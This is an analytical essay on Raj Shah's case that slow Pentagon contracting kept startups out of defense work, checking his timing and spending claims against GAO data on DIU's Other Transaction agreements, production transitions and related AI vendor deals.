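# Raj Shah's case for faster Pentagon contracting

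## Why Shah thinks slow buying keeps commercial technology out

Raj Shah argues that slow buying by the Pentagon, more than any reluctance in Silicon Valley, keeps commercial technology out of the armed forces. Shah, an American technology investor and reserve F-16 pilot, took over the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office in 2016. The office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and known until 2018 as Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), buys commercial technology such as software, drones and small satellites for military users. Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped run the office, told its story in the 2024 book *Unit X*.

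Before DIUx, Shah flew combat tours, ran the cybersecurity startup Morta Security and worked on strategy at Palo Alto Networks, the security company that bought Morta, according to the NATO Innovation Fund's *Raj Shah* profile. He is now managing partner of Shield Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm founded in 2021.

Shah's firm invests in companies that faster Pentagon contracts help. The National Security Innovation Network's *Investor Spotlight* (2023), a Pentagon page, lists its usual investment as $2 million to $8 million in young companies working on artificial intelligence, autonomy, cybersecurity and space. Defense Daily's *VC Firm Focused on AI, Autonomy, Cyber And Space Launches New Fund* puts the first fund at $186 million, and the Stimson Center's *Raj Shah* profile adds that Shah sits on the boards of several of the companies. Asked in Resilience Media's *From F-16s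 to Venture Capital* (2024) whether defense innovation is patriotism or business, Shah answered, "You can do well and do good at the same time." This financial interest is a good reason to check Shah's numbers against other sources, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### How the Pentagon ordinarily buys

An ordinary purchase begins with a requirement, a written list of what the product must be able to do. It then needs a line in the budget, which the Pentagon drafts and Congress has to fund each year. Only then do contracting officers run a competition under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for ordinary government contracts. *Defense Contracts* (2018), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this last stage. Officials issue a solicitation that sets out what they want and how they will judge proposals, companies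 submit them, officials assess the technology and the price, the two sides negotiate, and a contracting officer signs. On many contracts the company must also keep its books in a form that government auditors can inspect.

In *Lawfare Daily*, Kirchhoff explained why the Pentagon's contracting process is so elaborate (Goldsmith, Kirchhoff and Patja, 2024). Perhaps four companies in the world can make a stealth fighter, and the Pentagon is the only American buyer, so the government cannot rely on competition to hold the price down. Instead, it has something like 3,500 auditors inspect the costs. Kirchhoff accepts that this system protects taxpayers, but it is slow. By his account, the design of the F-35 fighter froze in 2001, and the aircraft became fully operational in 2016 with a processor slower than the one in a phone.

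Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has promised "commercial solutions first", and a section of the 2026 defense authorization act in effect requires the secretary's approval for every noncommercial purchase. But *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform*, a newsletter analysis of purchasing data, finds that reform has stalled.

### The argument

Shah summarized the case in *Silicon Valley and the Future of Warfare*, a 2024 Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview he gave with Kirchhoff. His argument starts with a change in who invents new technology. Ash Carter, the defense secretary who recruited them both, had argued in a 2001 paper that commercial technology would decide future conflicts. Federal research spending flattened after the Cold War while the consumer market grew rapidly, and by 2016, Kirchhoff says, each of the biggest technology companies was worth more than the entire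 US defense industry. The Pentagon could no longer assume that its own laboratories were ahead, especially in software.

The military needs to buy from private firms, many of them startups that spend more than they earn and depend on investors. Shah says a startup has to prove its worth about every 18 months to raise its next round of investment. A signed contract is good proof, but if the Pentagon takes longer than 18 months to decide, the startup has to raise that round with only an unfinished purchase, which proves very little, however much the military liked the product.

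Investors expect slow buying and steer startups away from it. Shah recalls that venture firms often told startups to avoid government work early on, and that his own first company got the same advice. Kirchhoff says investors would even withdraw their money. He compares a consumer technology market of $25 trillion with about $280 billion of Pentagon weapons spending, which makes the consumer market roughly ninety times larger, and selling to the Pentagon also involved more paperwork. As a result, Shah says, soldiers end up with older technology than civilians can buy in a shop.

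Shah's example comes from Iraq in 2006, when he was flying an F-16 near the Iranian border at about 500 miles an hour. The jet had no moving map to show him which side of the border he was on. That same year, a private pilot in a rented Cessna could have one by loading a $100 program onto an iPAQ, a handheld computer. Shah and several others in the squadron loaded the program onto iPAQs and carried them on combat missions. In a passage quoted on the review site Mal Warwick on Books, *Unit X* puts the price of the device at $300 and the jet at $30 million.

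Shah's iPAQ story shows the gap clearly, but it is weaker evidence that slow buying caused it. The iPAQ was already on sale, nobody had refused to sell the Air Force a map, and no startup had run out of money waiting for a contract. The failure was in the process for getting a cheap and obvious improvement into an existing aircraft. That is closer to another of Shah's themes, borrowed from former deputy defense secretary Bob Work, that the Pentagon has an "innovation adoption problem".

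Kirchhoff attributes the urgency to China, whose doctrine of military-civil fusion directs technology companies to keep their products open to the People's Liberation Army. A startup with useful technology may find an officer added to its board. The United States has no such power and has to win companies over as a customer, so being a bad customer does it more harm. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a 2026 article from the US Army War College's press, also concludes that American acquisition cannot keep up with the pace China achieves this way.

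### Checking the clock

Kirchhoff's and Shah's estimates of how long Pentagon contracting takes should be kept separate. Kirchhoff says a contract under the FAR takes 18 to 24 months. Shah says the average acquisition takes three to four years but does not say when that period begins.

Even a startup that closes a funding round on the day a military office begins a purchase, which is about the best possible timing, loses out on either Kirchhoff's figure or Shah's. On Kirchhoff's, the contract arrives between month 18 and month 24, so it comes at best just as the company needs its next round and at worst six months too late. On Shah's, the company has to go back to investors at month 18 and again at month 36 before anything is certain. This conclusion depends on whether the figures are right.

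Independent data point to shorter times, at least for the contracting stage. GAO's 2018 audit covered 129 weapons-related contracts from fiscal years 2014 to 2016, the period just before and around Shah's arrival. The median time from solicitation to signature was about nine months. Eighty-eight contracts took less than a year, 38 took one to two years and three took longer. The sample was not representative, so the results cannot be generalized to the whole department.

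GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) is much broader, covering every new award above $250,000 from 2019 to 2022. Its overall median for 2022 was only 32 days, but nearly four in five of the awards over the four years were orders under existing contracts, which newcomers don't have, so that figure doesn't refute Shah's argument. The median was 97 days for stand-alone contracts and 137 for research and development. For awards of $50 million or more, it rose from 185 days in 2019 to 255 in 2022.

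| What is timed | Where the clock starts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Startup funding round (Shah) | Previous round | About 18 months |
| FAR contract (Kirchhoff) | Start of the process | 18 to 24 months |
| Average acquisition (Shah) | Not stated | 3 to 4 years |
| 129 weapons contracts, 2014–16 (GAO) | Solicitation | Median about 9 months |
| Competitive Navy ship-command contracts, 2017 (GAO) | Before solicitation | Average 387 days |
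| Research and development awards, 2019–22 (GAO) | Solicitation | Median 137 days |
| Awards of $50 million or more, 2022 (GAO) | Solicitation | Median 255 days |

Most of these official figures leave out the early months, when officials study the market, write the requirement and look for money. The exception in the table is the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys the Navy's ships and tracks its contracts from the purchase request onward. Its competitive contracts above $750,000 took an average of 467 days in 2013 and 387 days, or about 13 months, in 2017. Kirchhoff's range looks plausible for the whole process once the time needed to settle a requirement and wait for a budget is included. But it is too high for negotiating a typical contract, which is how he has sometimes presented it. In the interview with Goldsmith and colleagues, he limited it to "most large contracts", which is easier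 to defend.

Shah's figure of three to four years is harder to assess. The Pentagon had no department-wide baseline when he ran DIUx, and the federal contract database began recording solicitation dates only in June 2018. The figure may well describe the time from a stated need to a signed deal. Delivery takes far longer for major weapons. Another GAO review, from 2024, found that programs that had delivered a first usable capability took 11 years on average to do so.

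The timing argument holds in a narrower form than Shah's, but it is still serious. A nine-month award fits inside an 18-month funding round if the company hears about the solicitation soon after raising money. If officials spent the previous year on the requirement while the company gave demonstrations and waited, the same award comes at month 21, which is too late. Founders also cannot plan a funding round around award dates that officials themselves often get wrong. The 129 contracts took from under a month to more than four years to award, and 23 of the 37 contracts on which GAO surveyed officials were awarded later than those officials had expected.

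Kirchhoff's point about accounting also needs qualifying. He describes startups having to keep two sets of books, but the FAR already has a simpler track for commercial products, and GAO notes that purchases on it are generally exempt from the demand for certified cost data. A company with a finished product and a list price should avoid much of the burden Kirchhoff describes. A company that the military wants to pay to develop or adapt something is more exposed, and much of military AI and autonomy falls in that group.

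### Business or philosophy

In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Shah says of Silicon Valley's distance from the Pentagon that "the issue wasn't philosophical, it was business". The obvious counterexample is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drone footage. Google was working on it but backed out after employees found out and protested. Slow contracting wasn't the reason, because Google already had the work and a company of its size doesn't need another funding round to survive.

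Shah replies that Maven "caused some noise" in the short run and contributed to a belief inside the Pentagon that technology companies could not be trusted. Shah attended some of the project's meetings and remembers engineers, many of them Indian and Chinese immigrants, who loved the work. Shah says the protesters had no connection with the project and were "a vocal minority". Shah adds that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all now keen on government business, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed attitudes across Silicon Valley.

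This first-hand testimony has some value, but a minority that can make one of the world's largest AI companies drop a military project is an obstacle, whatever its size. Shah's co-author, Kirchhoff, also describes the problem differently. He told Goldsmith and colleagues that DIUx urgently needed to persuade investors that the Pentagon could be a decent customer and to win over engineers with a deep aversion to military power, and he called the second task "ideological". He recalled that after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, Google would not host Carter on its campus, and the secretary gave his speech at Stanford instead.

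Shah's case is stronger for startups. DIUx began signing contracts outside the FAR, in about 60 days by Shah's account, and companies came forward once they saw that its contests led to real awards. One would expect this if business concerns had kept them away, although those that came forward were presumably the ones with the fewest objections to military work. Financial pressure could also steer startups away from defense. Fortune (2025) reports that the founders of Shield AI, a drone company not to be confused with Shield Capital, were unwilling to go commercial. Peter Levine, an investor who sits on the company's board, says that venture firms backing defense-first companies used to be "really, really uncommon, if non-existent".

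Venture capital put roughly $40 billion into defense and dual-use companies in 2025, more than double the year before, according to *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026), an essay by the venture investor Mela Louise Norman for the Center for a New American Security. Norman considers the early-stage problem "largely solved". So the part of Shah's account in which investors warn founders off the Pentagon describes 2016 much better than 2026. The timing is also a problem for his account, because Fortune dates the sharpest shift in investors' views to the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several years after DIUx had started signing fast contracts. War raises both expected sales and sympathy, so the surge does not settle whether investors were moved by business or conviction, but it does suggest that contract speed was only part of what had kept them away.

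Complaints about the Pentagon as a buyer have continued even though money is no longer short. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’*, reported in November that defense technology chiefs still blame its "Industrial Age" bureaucracy. They have an interest in saying so because they have products to sell. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has less at stake, and its list of obstacles to military AI is broader than Shah's, including a shortage of technical talent, too little willingness to take risks, and testing. In Conversations with Tyler's *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War*, Kirchhoff was asked whether law or institutional habit keeps the US military from adapting drones as quickly as Ukraine does. He answered that it was "completely cultural inertia".

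## How the fast contract works

DIU's fast contract uses a legal power called Other Transaction Authority, which lets the Pentagon sign agreements that the FAR does not govern. These agreements are called "other" because in law they are not contracts, grants, or cooperative agreements. DIU chooses which companies receive them through a competition it designed, the Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO). Other Pentagon offices use the same power but choose companies in other ways.

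### The law behind it

In 1989, Congress first gave the power to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the power was temporary and covered only research projects. Section 845 of the authorization act for fiscal 1994 extended it to prototypes. In November 2015, section 815 of the act for fiscal 2016 replaced that provision with a permanent one, now section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code. Section 815 also set out how a company that had won a competition and completed its prototype could receive a production award without competing again.

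This production path dates to section 815 of the fiscal 2016 act. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority to Support the Pivot*, a paper from the nonprofit research organization MITRE (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026), mistakenly dates it to the fiscal 2015 act, though an endnote cites the correct section.

Shah and Kirchhoff write in *Unit X* that Lauren Dailey, an acquisition specialist at DIUx, noticed the production clause in section 815 of the new law and worked out a procedure for using it, which Carter approved. DIUx introduced the CSO after Carter relaunched the office in May 2016.

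Congress meant section 815 to be used this way. The legislative reports collected in Wifcon's *Amendments to other transaction authority* show that the lawmakers who settled the final text wanted wider use of these agreements to reach "Silicon Valley startup companies and small commercial firms". The Senate committee urged the armed services to use the power as DARPA did, and complained of "interpretive and cultural barriers" to it. Dailey contributed a procedure that an office could repeat. This history also complicates Shah's account of slow buying, because some of the delay came from officials who already had a faster legal route and seldom used it.

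### What section 4022 allows

The legal meaning of "prototype" is much wider than a test model of a new machine. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the term includes a proof of concept, a business process, agile software development and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Under this definition, which Congress added in December 2022, a product already on sale can qualify if the military is trying it out for a new purpose.

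The project must also meet one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part "to a significant extent".
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

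A nontraditional defense contractor is a firm that, for at least a year before the Pentagon seeks offers, has held no defense contract or subcontract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Firms of any size can qualify, and GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional. An established defense company can easily meet the first condition by bringing in a nontraditional partner. Pentagon guidance counts a partner as a significant participant if it supplies a key new technology. From fiscal 2021 to 2024, about 94 percent of the money committed through these agreements went to projects that reported significant nontraditional participation, but the Pentagon does not know how much of that money reached the nontraditional firms.

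Once a project qualifies, the Pentagon and the company can negotiate from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". The FAR's standard clauses do not apply automatically, so the company can bargain over intellectual property. It also need not build an accounting system just for the government, which spares it the double bookkeeping Kirchhoff describes.

Officials must still hold a competition "to the maximum extent practicable", and federal procurement ethics rules also apply. A senior official must justify in writing any prototype agreement expected to cost more than $100 million. At DIU, that official is the director. If the expected cost is above $500 million, the Pentagon must also give Congress 30 days' notice.

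Agreements that pay more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records. The rule exempts companies that have signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, and many of the startups DIU wants to attract qualify for this exemption. GAO warns that these agreements could reduce accountability and transparency. Accepting that risk seems reasonable for a small trial at a fixed price, but it is harder to defend as the sums grow.

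### Why the second competition can disappear

An ordinary purchase might involve one competition to develop a product and another to produce it. Section 4022 lets officials skip the second if they chose the company competitively and it completed the prototype successfully. They may then give it the production work through an "other transaction" agreement or a standard contract, even if production wasn't in the original request for proposals.

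The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists an example. The Navy gave Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting firm, a contract worth up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy held no new competition, citing the exception for production that follows an other transaction prototype.

Avoiding another competition may save more time than the quick first award. Officials from two weapons programs that planned to use the production clause told GAO that this mattered more to them than whether the production deal fell under the FAR.

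The Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026), which sets the current rules for its competition, defines success fairly flexibly. A prototype succeeds if officials determine in writing that it met the project's key technical goals or its agreed measures of success. An unexpected result that justifies production also counts. Officials can make this finding for one useful part of a project while work on the rest continues.

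### From problem statement to signature

A CSO begins with a military unit's problem. DIU helps the unit describe the problem and checks whether companies already sell something that might solve it. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) gives the example of Harmonious Rook, a project that uses commercial data to detect disruption of satellite navigation. The Air Force and other government partners brought the problem, and DIU found several data analysis firms that might solve it, many of them new to government work.

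DIU then posts the problem on its website, in broader terms than an ordinary solicitation. It doesn't prescribe a design, so companies can propose approaches that the military had not considered. GAO gives these expected times for the stages:

| Stage | What happens | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | DIU and the military unit define the problem and study the market | Not specified |
| Short paper | Companies respond in about five pages or 15 slides | About 10 days |
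| Pitch, proposal and negotiation | DIU hears selected companies, requests full proposals and agrees terms | 60 to 90 days |
| Prototype | The company builds or adapts the product and the military tries it | 12 to 24 months |

The short paper describes the technology and briefly covers the company's finances, such as its fundraising or sales. Companies that DIU invites to pitch must add a rough price, a schedule and any limits on the government's use of their intellectual property. Only those that DIU selects after the pitch write a full proposal, with a statement of work and a firm price.

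This order matters to a small company because the company can lose a bid without spending much. For Hybrid Space Architecture, a project to link government and commercial communications networks, DIU received 132 proposals in the opening round and had signed nine agreements by the end of fiscal 2023. Under the FAR, a losing bidder may have to write a far longer proposal before it learns that it has lost.

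Shah's figure of about 60 days matches the lower end of GAO's range for the pitch, proposal and negotiation alone. With the opening round included, the time from posting to signature is 70 to 100 days, and the preparation beforehand has no set limit. Shah's figure is therefore a little low for the competition and too low for the whole process. GAO's times are expectations rather than measured results, so they don't show how fast DIUx was in 2016.

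Even 100 days is quick, but the gain over the ordinary route is smaller than Shah's comparison with a three-to-four-year acquisition suggests. DIU's expected schedule is five to ten weeks shorter than the 137-day median for the Pentagon's research and development awards. In a separate case, Space Force officials told GAO that a prototype agreement cut two to three months from a selection they had expected to take five months.

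A shortage of money can cancel the time saved. If DIU likes a pitch but has no funds for the project, the company can wait up to 180 days from the pitch to learn whether money has become available. If it hasn't, the company is no longer eligible under that problem statement.

The prototype takes much longer than the competition. Together they last roughly 14 to 27 months, so a startup may well need another funding round before it knows whether production will follow. It can at least show investors a signed agreement.

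The CSO's competition is also loose, because under DIU's rules officials judge each paper and pitch on its own merits and not against the others. That suits a problem with several possible answers, since DIU can sign more than one agreement and test the prototypes to see which works. But if it signs only one, a production deal many times larger than the prototype agreement may be based on a short paper, a pitch and a proposal that officials never had to rank against a rival's.

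### A drone that searches buildings

According to GAO, one of DIU's first projects met a need for a small commercial drone that could fly by itself and detect threats in tight spaces, including indoors. GAO doesn't name the maker or give a date or price, but the description fits Nova, a quadcopter that Shield AI built to search buildings ahead of troops.

The project suits section 4022 well. Satellite navigation is unreliable inside buildings and walls can block a pilot's radio link, so the useful product is largely the software that lets the drone find its own way. The military needed a trial to learn whether that software worked in a dark, cluttered house, and such a trial counts as a prototype under the law. A startup new to defense would also meet the participation condition without paying a third of the cost.

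Another of DIU's autonomy projects is better documented. It is a small underwater vehicle that finds and identifies objects on the ocean floor for the Navy, and the government committed $16.9 million to it. Two competing prototypes built under the fast contract were complete in 2019, but the Navy did not award a production contract for one of them until 2023.

### The AI companies' agreements

In 2025 the Pentagon used the same legal power to bring in companies much larger than DIU's early startups. That July, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, the most an agreement could pay. The office said it had used its own buying authority, so the awards did not come from DIU competitions (CDAO, 2025).

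At least two of the four awards were other transaction agreements. In its notice, the Department of Defense describes OpenAI's as a prototype agreement of this kind, and Anthropic describes its own as a two-year prototype agreement. In its announcement, the office calls all four only contract awards, so the legal form of Google's and xAI's is unclear.

The $200 million figure was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 of it, or 1 percent, to OpenAI at signature. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a record compiled from federal contract data, still showed a total of about $2 million at the end of March 2026, although the agreement had been extended by a year to June 2027. It also lists OpenAI as a large business, with significant nontraditional participation in the project and an exemption from the cost accounting standards.

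A prototype agreement can also limit how the military uses a product. DIU lets companies propose their own license terms, and when OpenAI announced its award, it said all uses had to follow its usage policies. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a vendor's power to set these limits depends on how the government buys. When a government-wide master agreement includes the vendor's use policy, for instance, individual agencies generally cannot override it. Other transaction agreements leave more to negotiation.

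In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the safety rules for Anthropic's models. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk to national security on February 27. In late March a federal district court declared the Pentagon's punitive measures unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction, according to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026).

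The dispute is weak evidence that fast contracting leaves the terms of use unsettled. Business Law Today describes a disagreement over terms that the two sides had already agreed to. A commentary from the University of Oxford describes the designation as an apparent attempt to rewrite the terms, and says the Pentagon could have ended the contract or held a new competition instead. A slower negotiation would not have prevented a customer from changing its mind. The FAR's process for negotiated purchases also lets agencies tailor usage rights, so the same dispute could have arisen there.

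The dispute does show how much depends on the wording of each agreement when no general law settles the question. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it "profoundly inadequate". The Pentagon responded by standardizing the terms in its favor. According to the Oxford commentary, a memorandum orders that all contracts include an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days. If officials insist on that clause, AI companies will have much less room to negotiate, whichever kind of agreement they sign.

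The Pentagon went on signing AI deals. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told Congress in May that it had reached agreements with eight American companies to put AI on its secret and top-secret networks (Michael 2026, *Science and Technology Posture*). He did not say what legal form the agreements took. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Anthropic was not among the companies.

### Buying something already finished

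Other Transaction Authority is poorly suited to buying a product that already works, because section 4022 requires a prototype and the companion law, section 4021, covers research. For example, a first trial of Shah's handheld moving map in an F-16 cockpit could have qualified as a pilot of commercial technology. If the trial had been awarded competitively and had succeeded, the Air Force could then have bought the map for other squadrons. But an office that just wanted to buy 500 of them from a shop would have had nothing to prototype, so it would have had to run a trial it did not need or use the FAR.

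Kwastel and Murphy want Congress to close this gap with a new section 4022a. It would let the Pentagon use other transaction agreements for purely commercial purchases, without requiring research, a prototype or any of the four conditions on who takes part. Officials would still hold a competition as far as practicable, or could rely on a "recent and relevant" earlier one. Kwastel and Murphy point out that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and several other agencies already have similarly broad powers.

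The case for 4022a is weaker than the case for section 815 was. As Kwastel and Murphy acknowledge, the FAR's simpler track already lets the Pentagon buy commercial products quickly. Removing the participation conditions would also let an established defense contractor use the agreements without partnering with a newcomer or putting its own money into the project. That might speed up some purchases, but it would do little to bring in the startups Shah has in mind.

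Kwastel and Murphy also want the Pentagon to repeal its own regulations on these agreements, which are narrower than the statute. The regulations allow prototype projects "directly relevant to weapons or weapons systems", whereas section 4022 covers anything directly relevant to making Pentagon personnel more effective. In *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States*, a June 2025 case about an Army business software system, the Court of Federal Claims said in a footnote that a challenge to the award based on this difference might have succeeded, but it did not rule on the point because Telesto had not raised it.

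The footnote concerns the weapons restriction and does not affect whether the Pentagon can buy finished products this way. Still, losing bidders could try using it to challenge agreements for office software and other business systems. The Pentagon could remove that risk by changing its regulations, but only Congress can drop the prototype requirement. In the authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress dropped it only for building and repairing military facilities.

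## What happens after the prototype

A company with a successful prototype may still wait years for an order, because the money that paid for the prototype usually can't pay for production. Pentagon offices fund prototypes mostly from research accounts. To buy a product in quantity, they need procurement money, which an armed service has to request in advance through a five-year budget plan. The gap between prototype funding and procurement funding is called the valley of death, and many startups fail or leave the defense market during it.

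### Waiting for a budget line

Suppose an Army unit finishes a successful trial in the spring of 2026 and wants a thousand more of the product. The follow-on production rule lets the Army buy them without a second competition, but it doesn't provide the money. By that spring, Army planners are already working on the budget for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. If they add the product right away and Congress passes the budget on time, production money arrives about 18 months after the trial. If they miss that budget, the company waits another year.

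Even when the process goes well, it takes up the full 18 months that a startup's funding round lasts. The Navy took four years, from 2019 to 2023, to award a production contract for its small underwater vehicle, and only one of the two prototypes won one. A startup waiting that long would have had to go back to investors at least twice with a finished product but no production order. The other prototype was still only "available to transition" when GAO reported on it in 2025. GAO does not explain the Navy's delay, but it cites DIU officials who said that a program office can struggle to secure long-term funding even when a prototype works.

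Two other projects in the same audit moved faster, and in both the military customer had planned for the funding. In a project on tracking cyber threats, U.S. Cyber Command was ready to pay for both the prototypes and production. All four prototypes were complete by early 2023, and three had led to production awards by September 2024. In a project that gives troops tools for using open-source data in targeting, the customer had included production in its future budgets before DIU took on the project. That prototype was complete in 2023, and DIU reported a production agreement in November 2024. GAO examined only six projects, and they were not a representative sample, but the contrast suggests that early budgeting can matter more to a startup than a quick first contract.

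### How many prototypes reach production

From fiscal 2016 to 2023, DIU signed 450 prototype agreements, with about $1.7 billion obligated on them. Its military and other government partners supplied more than 90 percent of that money, which is good evidence that they wanted the technology. Sixty-two of the agreements led to production awards, with a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion.

DIU reports a transition rate of 51 percent, yet 62 is only 14 percent of 450. The percentages differ because DIU counts projects rather than agreements, and includes only projects with at least one completed prototype. A project can include several agreements, and the one to link government and commercial communications networks had nine. If one of the nine reached production, the project would count as a success even if the other eight led to nothing.

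The 14 percent figure also understates the transition rate because it includes prototypes that were still under way. DIU signed 171 of the 450 agreements in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and a prototype normally takes one to two years. Even if all 62 transitions came from the 279 older agreements, the rate for those would be 22 percent. So DIU's figure is roughly how often a military problem leads to a production award, but a founder deciding whether to bid should expect much lower odds.

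GAO also found that about 85 percent of DIU's awards missed the 90-day target and that the average award took about 172 days. That average is nearly three times Shah's 60 days, and it removes most or all of the apparent advantage over the Pentagon's ordinary research and development awards, whose median was 137 days. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, because a few very slow awards can raise an average. Still, DIU officials now call the 60-to-90-day target an ideal.

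In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Shah recalled signing "dozens of contracts a quarter" and spending a couple of hundred million dollars in the first two years. His spending figure is about right, if a little low, since agreements from fiscal 2016 and 2017 came to about $316 million. But that total covered only 59 agreements, and even the busier year averaged about 12 a quarter, not dozens.

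In 2023 DIU adopted a larger goal, called DIU 3.0. DIU wanted to use commercial technology to fill the military's most critical gaps, at a scale that made a strategic difference. It planned to set measurable targets by February 2024 but still had none that September, so it could not show whether it was making progress. Even before DIU 3.0, it counted transitions without consistently saying how many would be enough.

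Later figures look similar. In the testimony *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, DIU's then director reported 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion (Beck, 2024). The testimony dates from May 2025, despite the year on its cover. DIU had added 13 transitions in fiscal 2024, and its cumulative transition rate had risen to 56 percent. If those 13 are counted the same way as the earlier 62, the total is 75, still 14 percent of all agreements.

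DIU defines a transition as any production or service contract with a government body that follows a completed prototype. A small order counts as much as a large one, and the product need not have reached any troops. Beck's successor, Owen West, set a stricter test. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2026), he says that the only measure of transition that matters is combat power in the hands of troops.

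### Where the money goes across the Pentagon

DIU is a small part of a larger system. GAO found that the Pentagon obligated $62.9 billion through other transaction agreements for prototypes and production from fiscal 2021 to 2024, with 90 percent of it going to prototypes.

Half the prototype money went through consortia, which are groups of companies, universities and nonprofits organized around a technology. A management organization runs each group and sends the government's requests to its members. This partly explains why ten vendors account for 57 percent of all the money. Four of the ten are consortium managers, and the largest, Advanced Technology International, passed on most of its $15.5 billion to members. Four others are established defense contractors: Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon. The last two are Microsoft and the drugmaker AstraZeneca, both of which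 count as nontraditional.

Production agreements came to about $6.6 billion over the four years. A prototype can also lead to a standard contract, which the Pentagon has no reliable way of tracking, so this figure does not show that nine-tenths of prototypes failed. When the Pentagon counted these contracts by hand for fiscal 2023, it listed 48, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts. Use of these agreements has grown rapidly for nearly a decade, but the Pentagon cannot say how often they lead to equipment being fielded.

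A production award can also go badly. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then scaled it back. The headsets had hardware and software problems. By April 2025, the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition for a different version.

GAO also looked at 18 weapon programs that had used prototype agreements. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for further development and then production. Two planned to use the follow-on production rule, two would keep buying through new prototype agreements, and four had not settled on an approach.

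Officials had several reasons for going back to the FAR:

- It gives them more information about a company's costs, so they are less likely to overpay. One official who had signed a production agreement thought the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract.
- It lets the government end a contract on its own and generally stops the company from doing so. Some other transaction agreements let the company walk away.
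- Some prototypes needed more development, so they did not qualify for the follow-on rule.
- Army leaders told some officials that their programs were too expensive for the looser agreements.

These are good reasons when the government is buying a missile from Raytheon. But the government's accounting rules are harder on a startup, which is exempt from them during the prototype and has to follow them at production. In two of the Army programs, nontraditional companies struggled with those rules. One program lost two to three months while the main contractor helped with compliance. In the other, the main contractor bought the smaller company. Its investors may have been happy, but the Pentagon lost an independent supplier.

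Established contractors led most of the 18 programs, so the programs are a poor guide to DIU's own projects. Officials told GAO that production agreements are better suited to commercial products and newer companies, which are the cases Shah cares about.

### The $70 billion claim

Shah said in 2024 that he thought several organizations had made "some $70 billion" of purchases through the approach DIUx introduced. Kirchhoff went further, calling his and Shah's new way of contracting "responsible for $70 billion worth of acquisition".

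| What is counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shah and Kirchhoff's claim, 2024 | About $70 billion |
| DIU's prototype agreements, fiscal 2016–23 (obligated) | $1.7 billion |
| Production awards that followed them (ceiling) | More than $5.5 billion |
| All Pentagon prototype and production agreements, fiscal 2021–24 (obligated) | $62.9 billion |
| The part of that total outside consortia | About $34 billion |

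The figure is plausible as a total for all the other transaction agreements the Pentagon had signed since 2016. Obligations for fiscal 2021 to 2023 alone came to about $45 billion, and in fiscal 2020 the Pentagon awarded about $9 billion for COVID-19 vaccines. But much of this spending had little to do with DIU's method. The Pentagon already spent $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2016, the year DIU introduced its own competition. Consortium competitions also differ from DIU's, because a consortium sends a request to its own members while DIU posts a problem publicly.

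DIU's prototype agreements account for about 2 percent of the $70 billion. The share rises to about 10 percent if production awards are counted at their full ceiling, which the government may never spend. DIU's example probably encouraged other offices to use these agreements, but GAO's data do not record how each office chose its companies, so nobody can work out how much of the growth DIU caused. It is fairer to say that DIU helped popularize a legal power that the Pentagon has used to spend about $70 billion, mostly on prototypes.

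### What to buy less of

Shah does not think faster contracts are enough. Asked whether the Pentagon was changing fast enough, he said the problem was scale, and that everyone favors innovation until they have to make trade-offs. "What are we going to buy less of?" he asked, listing troops, fighter jets and aircraft carriers. Kirchhoff suggested giving up a future carrier to pay for more experimental systems.

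Shah and Kirchhoff's example was Replicator, which the Pentagon launched in August 2023 to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) played a leading part in it. Kirchhoff put Replicator at about 0.7 percent of Pentagon weapons spending, and Shah wondered whether the right share was 1 percent or 5 percent. On Kirchhoff's figure of $280 billion for weapons, 0.7 percent is about $2 billion and 5 percent is $14 billion. Unless Congress added the other $12 billion, the services would have to cut other planned purchases to cover it.

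Replicator showed that DIU could move quickly when senior leaders backed a project. DIU asked companies for small unmanned boats in January 2024 and made three awards by that summer. By the end of the year the prototypes had succeeded, and the Navy could start negotiating for production. In May 2025 Beck said that Replicator would field "multiple thousands" of systems that summer, and that about three-quarters of the companies supplying it were nontraditional. That was a forecast made three months before the deadline, so it is weak evidence of what the troops received.

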